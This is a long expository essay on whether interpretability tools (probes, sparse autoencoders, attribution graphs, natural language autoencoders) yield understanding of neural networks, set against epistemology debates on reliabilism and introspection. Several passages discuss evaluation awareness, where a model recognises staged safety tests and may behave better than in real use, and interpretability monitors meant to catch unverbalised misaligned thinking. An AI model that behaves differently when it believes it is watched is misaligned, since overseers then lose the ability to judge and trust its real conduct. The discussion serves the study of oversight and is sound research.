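# Whether interpretability explanations amount to understanding of a neural network, and how the methods are validated

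## Interpretability methods and the explanations they give

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the inside of neural networks to find out what they have learned and how they turn inputs into outputs. The field exists because nobody writes a neural network's rules by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose a network's general shape, its training data and a goal, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the network does well at the goal.

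Researchers have built many tools to close that gap. Here, an explanation method is any procedure that takes a network and returns a human-readable claim about its inner workings, in the form of a highlighted picture, a label, a diagram or an English sentence. What a person gains from such a claim and what would show it to be right are partly philosophical questions, but answering them usefully requires some idea of what the methods do.

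### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing an input into numbers representing an output by multiplying, adding and applying simple functions. The calculation runs in stages called layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Each number in the list comes from a single unit of the layer, called a neuron.

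Most current work concerns language models, and nearly all of those are transformers, a design that cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token up through the layers. A layer adds to the list it receives and passes on the total. Leaving out some rescaling, the list h that comes out of layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where the attention term is what the layer fetches from other tokens, and the MLP term (for "multi-layer perceptron", a small network inside the layer) is what it then works out for each token separately. At the top, the model turns the final list into a prediction of the next token.

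Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 8,192 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 8,000 activations, one per token at each layer, or about 65 million numbers. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can record all of them, which neuroscientists cannot do for the activity of a brain.

Because the numbers come without meanings, someone with the full printout could redo the arithmetic and arrive at the model's answer without knowing whether the model worked it out, recalled it from training, or picked option B because option B is often right. Barez and colleagues note that two networks can compute the same outputs from the same inputs in radically different ways, so watching the outputs doesn't settle the question either.

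One approach is to try to read a network one neuron at a time. A neuron could fairly be called a neuron for blue if its value were high whenever the word "blue" appeared and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that value made the output more or less related to blue. Early researchers found some neurons like that, but they also found neurons that seemed to represent several unrelated things. The most famous, in an image network, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons and letting the concepts overlap.

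That is still a hypothesis, and recent work disputes it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence, and that most neurons make sense as they are. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also hold that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Even if they are right, someone still has to describe what a neuron responds to, and that description can be wrong whatever the unit of analysis.

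### What the methods produce

An attribution map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an input that most affected an output. For text, the map is the input with some words shaded. For an image classifier that labels a photograph "dog", the simplest method calculates how much the "dog" score would change if each pixel changed very slightly (the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel), and makes the pixel brighter the larger the change. The result might be a darkened copy of the photograph with a bright patch over the muzzle and ears. This shows that the output was sensitive to those pixels, but not whether the network detected a muzzle, a texture of fur, or some pattern for which people have no word. A reader who concludes that the network called this a dog because of its face is therefore inferring more than the map shows.

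A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect one chosen property. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for whether a prompt looks to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct like a test or like deployment, meaning ordinary use. They collected pairs of short texts, one on the "test" side and one on the "deployment" side, and recorded the activations at each of the 80 layers. At each layer they subtracted the average activation for one side from the average for the other. This difference is itself a list of numbers, w, which points from one kind of text towards the other. To classify a new prompt they took the activation h of each token at a chosen layer, multiplied it entry by entry with w and added up the products, and averaged the results over all T tokens:

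score = (1/T) × Σ (h · w)

Depending on which side of a threshold the score falls, the output is "test-like" or "deployment-like".

Here a reader would conclude that the network has registered the prompt as a test, but the label "test-like" came from the researchers' choice of text pairs. In one of their training sets, both texts in a pair asked the model whether it was aware of being evaluated, and they differed only in whether the answer was yes or no. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of text. Finding out whether the network uses that information requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal state and observe whether the output changes as predicted.

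Probes find only what their builders go looking for. Sparse autoencoders start without a list of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a very large stock of directions:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for the given input. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a language model reads the passages on which each feature is strongest and writes a label. Nguyen and colleagues used features that the company Goodfire had already extracted from layer 50 of the same Llama model. One is labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)". A typical output lists such labels beside a token, each with its feature's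 strength.

A reader would take the list to mean that the network is representing cutesy emoticons at this point in the text. For that to be true, the decomposition has to divide the activation into pieces that matter to the network, and the label has to describe the piece correctly. These are separate conditions, but the word "feature" makes that easy to miss. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word both for something inside the network, such as a direction among its activations, and for the thing in the world that the direction is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the thing inside the network a vehicle and what it represents its content. A sparse autoencoder produces candidate vehicles, and each label is a hypothesis about what one of them represents.

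A circuit is a part of the network's calculation that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. Unlike probes and features, it describes how one step leads to another. Researchers draw it as a diagram in which the nodes are components or features and the arrows show how information flows between them. The textbook example continues repeated patterns using two nodes, both attention heads (units that move information between tokens). If a text has already contained "Marta Kowalczyk" and now reaches "Marta" again, the first head has marked each token with the token before it, so the second can find the token that followed the earlier "Marta" and copy it.

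An attribution graph is a diagram of the same sort for a single input, usually with features as its nodes. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs to study how the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 model completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model has written any of the second, the graph already has a node for "rabbit", with arrows towards the words to come. A reader of the graph concludes that the model picked its rhyme first and then wrote a line to reach it. This is a stronger claim than a map or probe would suggest, because it concerns the steps that produced the output. However, researchers usually trace these graphs through a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, so a graph describes the original only as far as the stand-in computes in the same way.

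The newest family of methods uses a language model to write the descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards text that lets the second model rebuild the original activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied an NLA to the same couplet in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The output for the end of the first line is several short paragraphs of guesses about a playful poem, and it repeatedly mentions a rabbit. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), includes another sample, from a staged scenario in which Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer. It reads, "This feels like a constructed scenario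 designed to manipulate me."

Almost everyone who reads that sentence will conclude that it describes what the model was thinking. This format is the easiest to read, but that can mislead, because the model that writes the text would write just as fluently if the content were false. Anthropic itself warns that these explanations can be wrong. Some related methods are more minimal, such as the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

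Most of these tools are also trained. Shone and Dunlap point out that a probe needs labelled examples and a sparse autoencoder needs a dictionary of features. An NLA needs two language models. Their output therefore depends on how the tools were built as well as on the network under study.

### Three things to keep apart

An attribution map can be an excellent explanation of a bad network. For example, if a network reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, the map may highlight the corner of the image where the hospital prints its name. This may be accurate, even though most people would first think the explanation had failed, because the network may have learned which hospitals send the sickest patients. Whether the map correctly shows what drove the network's answer is independent of whether that answer is the right diagnosis. A map that highlights the lungs can be wrong about what the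 network relied on, and a network that does rely on the lungs can still misdiagnose.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian, an inference based on spurious cues. If the text was accurate, it described a mistake the model had made.

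Understanding also depends on who reads the explanation. Suppose two doctors both learn, correctly, that the printed name drove the result. One realizes that the network will be useless on scans from a hospital whose scans it wasn't trained on, and that covering the corner would change its answers. The other can't say what follows from the fact. Both have the same true explanation, but only the first understands much about the network. Whether the network understands anything about medicine is a separate question that doesn't affect this point.

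When an explanation makes sense to people, they often conclude that it describes how the network produced its answer, and then that the answer is probably right, but each conclusion needs its own evidence.

### A model that "believes it is being tested"

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it behaves safely in staged situations. A model that recognises the staging might behave better than it would in real use, so developers already use interpretability tools to check whether this is happening, including when the model's written output gives no sign of it. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the procedure in the system card (the developer's published account of its testing) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examines each transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10 on whether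 Claude "internally treats the situation as a test". A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect this state to a concrete choice the model made.

Suppose an engineer runs a tool on a transcript and the output is "the model believes it is being tested". The engineer set up the test, so they know the model is being tested, but they don't know whether the model believes it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates three facts that "believes" can cover here: that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, that the model says it is in a test, and that the difference affects what the model does. A probe alone can test only the first. In the everyday sense of the word, people act on their beliefs and can usually report them, so an engineer who reads "believes" that way assumes all three. Whether networks have beliefs at all is also an unresolved philosophical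 question. Williams and colleagues similarly ask whether current models have the cognitive states that lying requires.

Even if the output is correct, the engineer may have gained only a true sentence, with no evidence that the tool is reliable. An engineer who has seen the tool get many earlier cases right has some reason to trust the sentence. One who can say which detail of the scenario the model responded to, and what it would have done without that detail, is better placed still, or at least differently placed. These are different gains, and it isn't obvious which of them a decision to release the model requires.

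Evidence that the tool works has to come from somewhere other than the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their measurements of this kind against the truth, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. Asking the model doesn't help much because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, a question like "Does this look like a test?" is itself a sign of a test. The model's written output doesn't help in the cases that matter most, where it doesn't mention testing. If the tool's sentence sounds right to the engineer, that is mainly evidence of what the engineer finds plausible.

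An interpretability tool could pass every reasonable check and still tell its users no more about how the network works than a thermometer tells them about the causes of a fever. This possibility now matters in practice. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, now puts more of its effort into work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they do not put into words, and an engineer using such a monitor will often have little to go on besides its output.

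## Reliable processes and reliability that the knower can see

Most people who take a child's temperature couldn't explain how the thermometer works. They believe the reading anyway, and that seems reasonable. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think it is enough that thermometers of this kind are usually accurate. Others think the parent also needs a reason to believe that they are, such as a memory of earlier readings that turned out to be correct.

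The dispute is about when a belief is justified, which means roughly that the person does well to hold it. This is a question in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Someone who guesses correctly by luck doesn't know the answer, and the usual explanation is that the guess lacks justification.

### Two definitions

Philosophers have often assumed that anyone with a justified belief can say what justifies it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave up that assumption. Goldman started with ways of forming beliefs that everyone regards as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, and pointed out that they often lead to error. Perception, memory, sound reasoning and introspection (observing one's own mind) mostly lead to true beliefs. Goldman concluded that what matters is the process that caused the belief. Without the technicalities, the theory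 is this:

According to process reliabilism, a person's belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the person had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give it up.

A reliable process tends to produce true beliefs. It can sometimes fail, so a justified belief can be false, and Goldman leaves vague how often it can fail and still count as reliable. How broadly to define "the process" is a separate difficulty, known as the generality problem. Flawless reasoning from false premises can still lead to a false conclusion, so Goldman requires reasoning to produce mostly true beliefs only when it starts from true ones. The starting beliefs must also be justified.

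The second half of the definition is there because of a hypothetical case. Jones has real memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that these memories are fake. He keeps believing his memories anyway. Memory is reliable and these memories are genuine, but Jones still seems unjustified in believing them.

Goldman repairs the theory by asking what would have happened if Jones had used the evidence he already had. Jones would have stopped trusting those memories, so he isn't justified in trusting them. Goldman rejects the alternative of requiring Jones to believe, on good grounds, that his memory is reliable, partly because animals and young children surely have some justified beliefs without having any beliefs about where they come from. On this theory, a person can be justified without evidence that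 a process is reliable, but can lose that justification by having evidence that it is unreliable.

Goldman's other example is someone who learned a fact from compelling evidence years ago and has since forgotten the evidence. This person couldn't defend the belief if asked. Goldman thinks the belief is still justified, and most people's general knowledge is probably like this.

The older view puts the justification where the believer can find it. Its best-known modern defenders are Roderick Chisholm and Laurence BonJour.

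(2) The access requirement: a person's belief is justified only if the person can become aware, by reflection, of everything that makes it justified.

This follows a definition by BonJour, quoted in Hauptli's (2013) *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes stronger and weaker versions of the requirement. In a modest version, people need access to their grounds, such as an experience or evidence. Chisholm's more ambitious version says that people also have access to whether they have adequate justification. Theories are called internalist if they make justification depend wholly on what is internal to the thinker in this way, and externalist if they let outside facts count, as Goldman's does.

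Much of the appeal of (2) comes from treating justification as a matter of duty. If a belief is justified when a person can hold it without breaking any duty, it seems unfair to call it unjustified because of a fact they had no way to detect. Critics reply that people can't choose their beliefs as they choose their actions, so they may not have duties about what to believe. Some add that a person who reasons blamelessly and goes wrong has an excuse, which isn't the same as a justification.

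### Norman, Truetemp and the chicken sexer

BonJour presented the most famous objection to externalism in 1980. He imagined Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable on certain subjects, in conditions that usually hold. Norman has no evidence for or against the claim that clairvoyance exists, or the claim that he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, though he has seen no news report and had no vision. The belief is true, and his clairvoyance produced it.

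A reliable process caused the belief, so (1) seems to imply that it is justified. BonJour thinks it plainly isn't, because to Norman the belief is a hunch, and he has no more reason to trust it than any other. The case is meant to show that reliability is not enough for justification.

Keith Lehrer's 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge* makes a similar point with a thought experiment. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man named Truetemp. The device combines an accurate thermometer with a tiny computer that turns its readings into thoughts, and Truetemp doesn't notice the sensor on his scalp. He often thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees or some other temperature. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks his thoughts against an ordinary thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp has correct information but doesn't know that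 it is 104 degrees, because he doesn't know that these thoughts are reliable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts that David Armstrong had earlier compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Truetemp's beliefs fit that comparison almost literally, yet many readers still feel that he is missing something.

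Reliabilists have several answers. One relies on the second half of (1). Norman has presumably had beliefs pop into his head before and found that many were wrong. If he had thought about that, he would have dropped this belief, so he may be in the same position as Jones. But this answer works only if Norman has such a history, and BonJour could describe a Norman who doesn't.

Goldman later answered that people keep a mental list of processes they regard as reliable and another of processes they regard as unreliable, and call a belief justified if its source is on the first list or closely resembles something on it. Clairvoyance resembles items on most people's second list, so they judge Norman harshly even after hearing that his power works. This is plausible psychology, but it mainly explains why people *call* Norman unjustified, and BonJour could accept all of it and still say that they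 are right.

Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a system that developed through a mixture of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Readers of the Norman story tend to imagine that he acquired his power in some recent accident, which would disqualify it. Truetemp's implant fails the condition even more clearly. The drawback is that a person born with clairvoyance that developed as eyesight does could have justified beliefs about the President's whereabouts without any idea why.

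Other externalists accept that conclusion and offer cases where it seems more plausible. Amia Srinivasan gives one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reprints. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. The friend's father is welcoming and generous, and the conversation is friendly, but Nour leaves convinced that he is racist against Arabs. She can't point to anything he did, and would say that she "just knows". He is in fact racist, and Nour unconsciously picked up on subtle cues he gave. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

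Nour and Norman both have a true belief from a reliable source that they can't identify. If Nour seems better off, one likely reason is that readers already have plenty of evidence that people pick up on social cues, and none that anyone is clairvoyant. This suggests that evidence of reliability affects a reader's verdict even when only the reader has it.

The externalists' more realistic example is the chicken sexer. Hatcheries want to separate female chicks from males soon after they hatch, when the two look almost the same. In the version philosophers tell, a skilled sexer sorts chick after chick correctly but has no idea how, presumably guided by a visible cue that the sexer doesn't notice. (Real sexers know more than this, since their training at least teaches them where on the chick to look.) It seems perverse to deny that the sexer knows which chicks are female. Externalists conclude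 that a person can know something without being able to find what makes the belief a good one.

Internalists can answer that a working chick sexer does have an accessible reason. During training, someone told the sexer which judgements were right and which were wrong. The sexer remembers that mistakes became rare, and this is a good reason to trust the next judgement. Without that feedback, the sexer would be like Norman, the clairvoyant whose beliefs are reliable but who has no reason to think so. Richard Foley concludes instead that the sexer may know without believing rationally. Philosophers still disagree about whether knowledge requires justification at all.

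### The new evil demon

Norman's case suggests that reliability isn't sufficient for justification. A second case, which several philosophers published in the mid-1980s, suggests that it isn't necessary either. In it, a demon feeds false perceptions to everyone in another world. Those people seem to see tables, trees and friends, but none of these things are there. Perception in their world is unreliable, so (1) implies that their everyday beliefs are unjustified. But they have the same experiences as people in this world and reason from them just as carefully. If a person here is justified in believing that there is a table in the room, the demon's victim seems to be justified too.

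One reply, based on Goldman's list, is that people approve of the victims' beliefs because perception is on everyone's list of good processes. Juan Comesaña replies that "reliable" is ambiguous. The victims' way of forming beliefs is reliable in our world and unreliable in theirs, and a speaker who calls the beliefs justified may mean that it is reliable in ours. Others, following Timothy Williamson, deny that the victims have the same evidence. If a person's evidence consists of what they know, then people who know less have less evidence, however similar things look to them. Externalists who take this line usually say that the victims' beliefs have some other merit, which might be that they are blameless.

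None of these replies has ended the argument. *Internalism and externalism in epistemology* (Vahid, 2017) says that externalists have struggled to explain the intuition about the demon's victims, and that both sides have compromised so much that pluralism has become a serious option. On a pluralist view, "justified" stands for more than one good thing. Even so, *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) describes reliabilism as one of the leading theories of justification.

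Pluralism looks attractive partly because internalists and externalists often seem to be answering different questions. In a passage on The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour*, BonJour calls externalism "simply irrelevant" to the problems that interest him, because having a reason is by nature internal. Someone choosing a witness wants the one whose statements are usually true, but the witness, deciding what to believe, can't use that standard directly and has to go by the reasons available.

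### Sosa's two levels of knowledge

Ernest Sosa's theory keeps both ideas by assigning them to different grades of knowledge. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target because of a lucky gust of wind or because the archer is skilled. A belief that is true because of the believer's competence, like a shot that hits because of skill, is what Sosa calls animal knowledge. It doesn't require any thoughts about the competence, so a dog that sees its owner coming up the path has it. Reflective knowledge also requires the person to have a view of how the belief came about and why a belief from that source is likely to be true.

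Norman and Truetemp might then have animal knowledge at best, and people sense that they lack reflective knowledge. This explains why people have conflicting intuitions about the cases. An internalist may still object that animal knowledge is just accurate registering, which thermometers also do, and shouldn't count as knowledge. An externalist may ask what reflective knowledge adds. When Goldman considered requiring a reliably formed belief about one's own reliability, one worry was why the second belief's reliable origin should improve the standing of the first.

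A partial answer is that the second belief is useful. Someone who knows that a source is good can decide when to rely on it and defend that decision to others, which matters a great deal if they also have to act on it. But Sosa's description of reflective knowledge still does not distinguish having a reason to think a source is good from understanding how it works, though a person can have one without the other.

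### Being reliable, having evidence of it, and seeing how it works

Three different things can be true of a process and the person who uses it:

(a) The process is reliable.

(b) The person holds evidence that it is reliable, such as a track record.

(c) The person sees how it works.

Norman and Truetemp have only (a), while the sexer who remembers a training record has (a) and (b). Truetemp could get (b) without the surgeon's help by comparing his thoughts about the temperature with a wall thermometer for a month. He would get (c) only if someone explained the implant to him.

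Having (b) doesn't require (c). Suppose a cook tests a new thermometer. It reads 0 °C in melting ice and 100 °C in boiling water at sea level, and over the following weeks its readings match those of two other thermometers. The cook now has good evidence that the readings are right, without knowing whether the thermometer contains a liquid, a metal strip or a chip. Goldman makes the same point in a footnote with a stranger process. If people in some world learned from experience that wishful thinking came true, and relied on it for that reason, their beliefs would be justified even if they never found out why it worked.

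(c) doesn't guarantee (a) either. Suppose a physics teacher understands how a mercury thermometer works: the mercury expands as it warms, a narrow tube makes the expansion visible, and a printed scale converts the height of the column into degrees. If the scale on this thermometer has slipped so that every reading is three degrees too high, the teacher will get every temperature wrong despite having only true beliefs about the mechanism. A complete account of this particular thermometer would include the slipped scale, but learning about it would show the teacher that the thermometer is unreliable without making it any more reliable.

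Evidence can also mislead, so (b) doesn't guarantee (a) either. A thermometer that agrees with others all summer may fail in a freezer. Here (c) can help by showing where a thermometer with a good record is likely to fail. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so anyone who knows the tube contains mercury can predict that the thermometer will be useless in the coldest parts of a Siberian winter, even if it has never been wrong before, while the cook would learn this only when it failed.

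Norman could meet BonJour's access requirement without (c). If he had a diary of his earlier hunches about the President, and nearly all of them were correct, he would have a reason that he could find by reflection, even if he had no idea how clairvoyance works. His belief would then rest on an ordinary inference from a record, and most internalists should be content with that. They object to (a) without (b). *Externalism and Conditional Reasons* discusses BonJour's complaint that externalism leaves people with merely conditional reasons. Norman can say "if my hunches are reliable, I have good reason to believe this", but (a) alone doesn't entitle him to drop the "if".

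Not everyone accepts that a knower needs to see that his process is reliable. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's case against externalism depends on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility demand. That may be right about justification in general, but if a person has to choose between two instruments, the fact that one of them is reliable doesn't help without some sign of which one it is.

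### Whether people can see how their own minds work

The access requirement would be an odd one if people rarely met it themselves. A well-known line of experiments suggests that people often can't observe the causes of their judgements, although they appear able to because they usually answer at once when asked why they believe or prefer something.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study in which researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People tended to prefer the right-most pair, choosing it almost four times as often as the left-most. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look at the interviewer.

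In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and later named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, these hints doubled the rate of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

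Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people in this position work out what would plausibly cause such a response, without looking inward, and report the answer as though they had observed it. If so, a stranger should identify the causes just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about a job applicant and judged her on four qualities. The files varied in five details, such as whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw a file, guessed how much such details would influence someone.

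For judgements of intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the details, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. But the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For how much the women liked the applicant, their reports correlated at −0.31, and the outsiders' guesses were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess, not just correct, to show that someone is aware of what influenced them. This test is demanding but seems fair, since without it a good theory of people in general would count as self-knowledge.

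The 1977 studies have weaknesses, several of them noted in the paper. Some people may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The hint and the familiar box may both have helped bring "Tide" to mind, so a student who mentioned the box wasn't necessarily wrong. The results also show only that position influenced many of the shoppers, not which ones.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this last problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had *not* chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited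 time to choose between very different faces noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps that people only reported in interviews afterwards, participants detected at most 26% overall. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that these interviews also confirmed that participants weren't just afraid to say that something odd had happened.

Participants who missed a swap explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, which can't have been reasons for the original choice. A few instead cited features of the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Independent raters found no difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in how emotional, specific or confident they were. This shows that detail and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is genuine, though it doesn't prove that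 people also invent their reasons for real choices.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the samples. Participants detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) predates the card trick but gives the main reply to Nisbett and Wilson. Ericsson and Simon agree that people often invent explanations, and argue that psychologists can predict when. In their model, people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They can't report what never got there, and if pressed, they infer an answer. In many of the studies in the 1977 review, researchers asked for information that had never been in short-term memory.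 Some asked people why they had behaved differently from another group, though nobody had made that comparison during the task. Some asked how people would have reacted in different circumstances. In other studies, the researchers asked too late, or the question contained enough information for people to answer it without remembering anything.

Reports are much more accurate when people say what they are thinking as they go. In one experiment Ericsson and Simon describe, participants sorted cards and stated the rule they were following on each trial. They put the card somewhere other than where they had said they would in only 11 of 34,408 trials. That is impressive, although stating a rule and then following it is simpler than working out what caused a preference. Ericsson and Simon compare verbal reports to a pan balance, and say that anyone who uses either to collect data needs at least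 a rudimentary theory of how it works. In effect, they want (c) as a guide to where they can expect (a).

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a recent philosophical reply, goes further and argues that the stocking study tested the wrong thing. Position was a cause of the shoppers' decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself. On this view, someone can be well aware of weighing up four pairs of stockings without being aware of everything that led them to choose one. This protects introspection but makes it less informative, since a person who asks "why did you choose that one?" usually wants to know what led to the choice.

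The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan. People mostly cannot see the process that leads from an influence to a judgement. Modest internalists can accept this, because they require access to the grounds for a belief, not to the mental processes behind it. They can also distinguish *having* a good reason from believing something *because of* it. A shopper who notices that some stockings really are finely knit has a reason to think them well made, whatever actually produced the belief. But the shopper may be unable to tell by reflection whether that reason produced it. So people often meet the modest access requirement, but they rarely see how their own judgements work, and they trust many of those judgements anyway because of their track record. Anyone who insists on seeing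 how a neural network works before trusting it is asking for more than people usually know about their own judgements.

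## Trusting an opaque network and trusting an opaque explanation method

People who want to see inside a neural network before trusting it usually say that nobody can follow what it does. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined this kind of opacity while writing about computer simulations. In his definition, quoted in *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", which are roughly the steps that matter to whether its output is right.

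A process can be opaque to one person and not to another. Durán and Formanek give the example of a program that only prints "hello world", which isn't opaque to a programmer who knows the machine's circuits well enough to justify each step. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque if human limits on time, memory and attention prevent anyone from knowing all the relevant steps.

Large neural networks are essentially opaque because they compute too many numbers for a person to follow, even though none of the steps are hidden. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produces about 65 million numbers for a 100-token prompt, and reading them at one per second would take just over two years.

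Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, thinks that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without opening the network up to find the steps that matter. The paper defines the opposing view, which is that a person is justified if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person has reasons to believe that it did arrive at it that way. Explanation methods are meant to meet this demand. LIME, a widely used one, fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single case. If a system predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. A doctor who reads the list seems to gain the reasons that were missing from the prediction alone.

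### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's process reliabilism to computers. If a person believes something because a reliable computation produced it, the belief is justified. They borrow a comparison from Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good espresso that a bad machine made by luck does not:

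P(next result is right | reliable process) > P(next result is right | unreliable process that got lucky)

This is hard to dispute, but it only helps someone who can tell whether their process is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore also require evidence of reliability, which Goldman does not, and scientists clearly work hard to collect such evidence. In the thermometer example, computational reliabilism requires that the thermometer be reliable and that its user have evidence of this, but not that the user understand how it works. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) therefore calls the view a hybrid of externalism and internalism.

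The evidence comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators. The 2018 paper has four of them, for simulations:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several models on different assumptions and see which results survive. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, one made of individual people and the other of populations linked by travel, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although one of them infected 5–10% more of the population.
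- **A history of successes and failures.** A technique that has worked many times lends support to the next program that uses it. Failures count too. The software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing, and programmers changed their habits because of cases like it.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall in a believable range. Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, since experts can be idiosyncratic.

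Durán now sorts the indicators for machine learning into three types. Technical performance covers accuracy, error rates and tests on unfamiliar data. Computer-based scientific practice covers whether the algorithm incorporates accepted theories and the knowledge of people in the field. The social construction of reliability is mostly the ordinary process in which other researchers argue about the results, try to replicate them, and accept or reject them. Durán has no formula for weighing these types against each other and admits that they can conflict.

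Durán argues that accuracy isn't enough, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photographs, it scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Durán holds that no score, however high, would justify believing that a person is a criminal because the network says so, since the network has no connection to anything researchers know about crime. A strict reliabilist can't accept this, because if the network sorted new people correctly nearly every time, beliefs based on it would come from a reliable process. The better objection, which Durán makes only in a footnote, is that success on one collection of photographs is poor evidence that the network would work on anyone else.

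### Two ways to justify a drug

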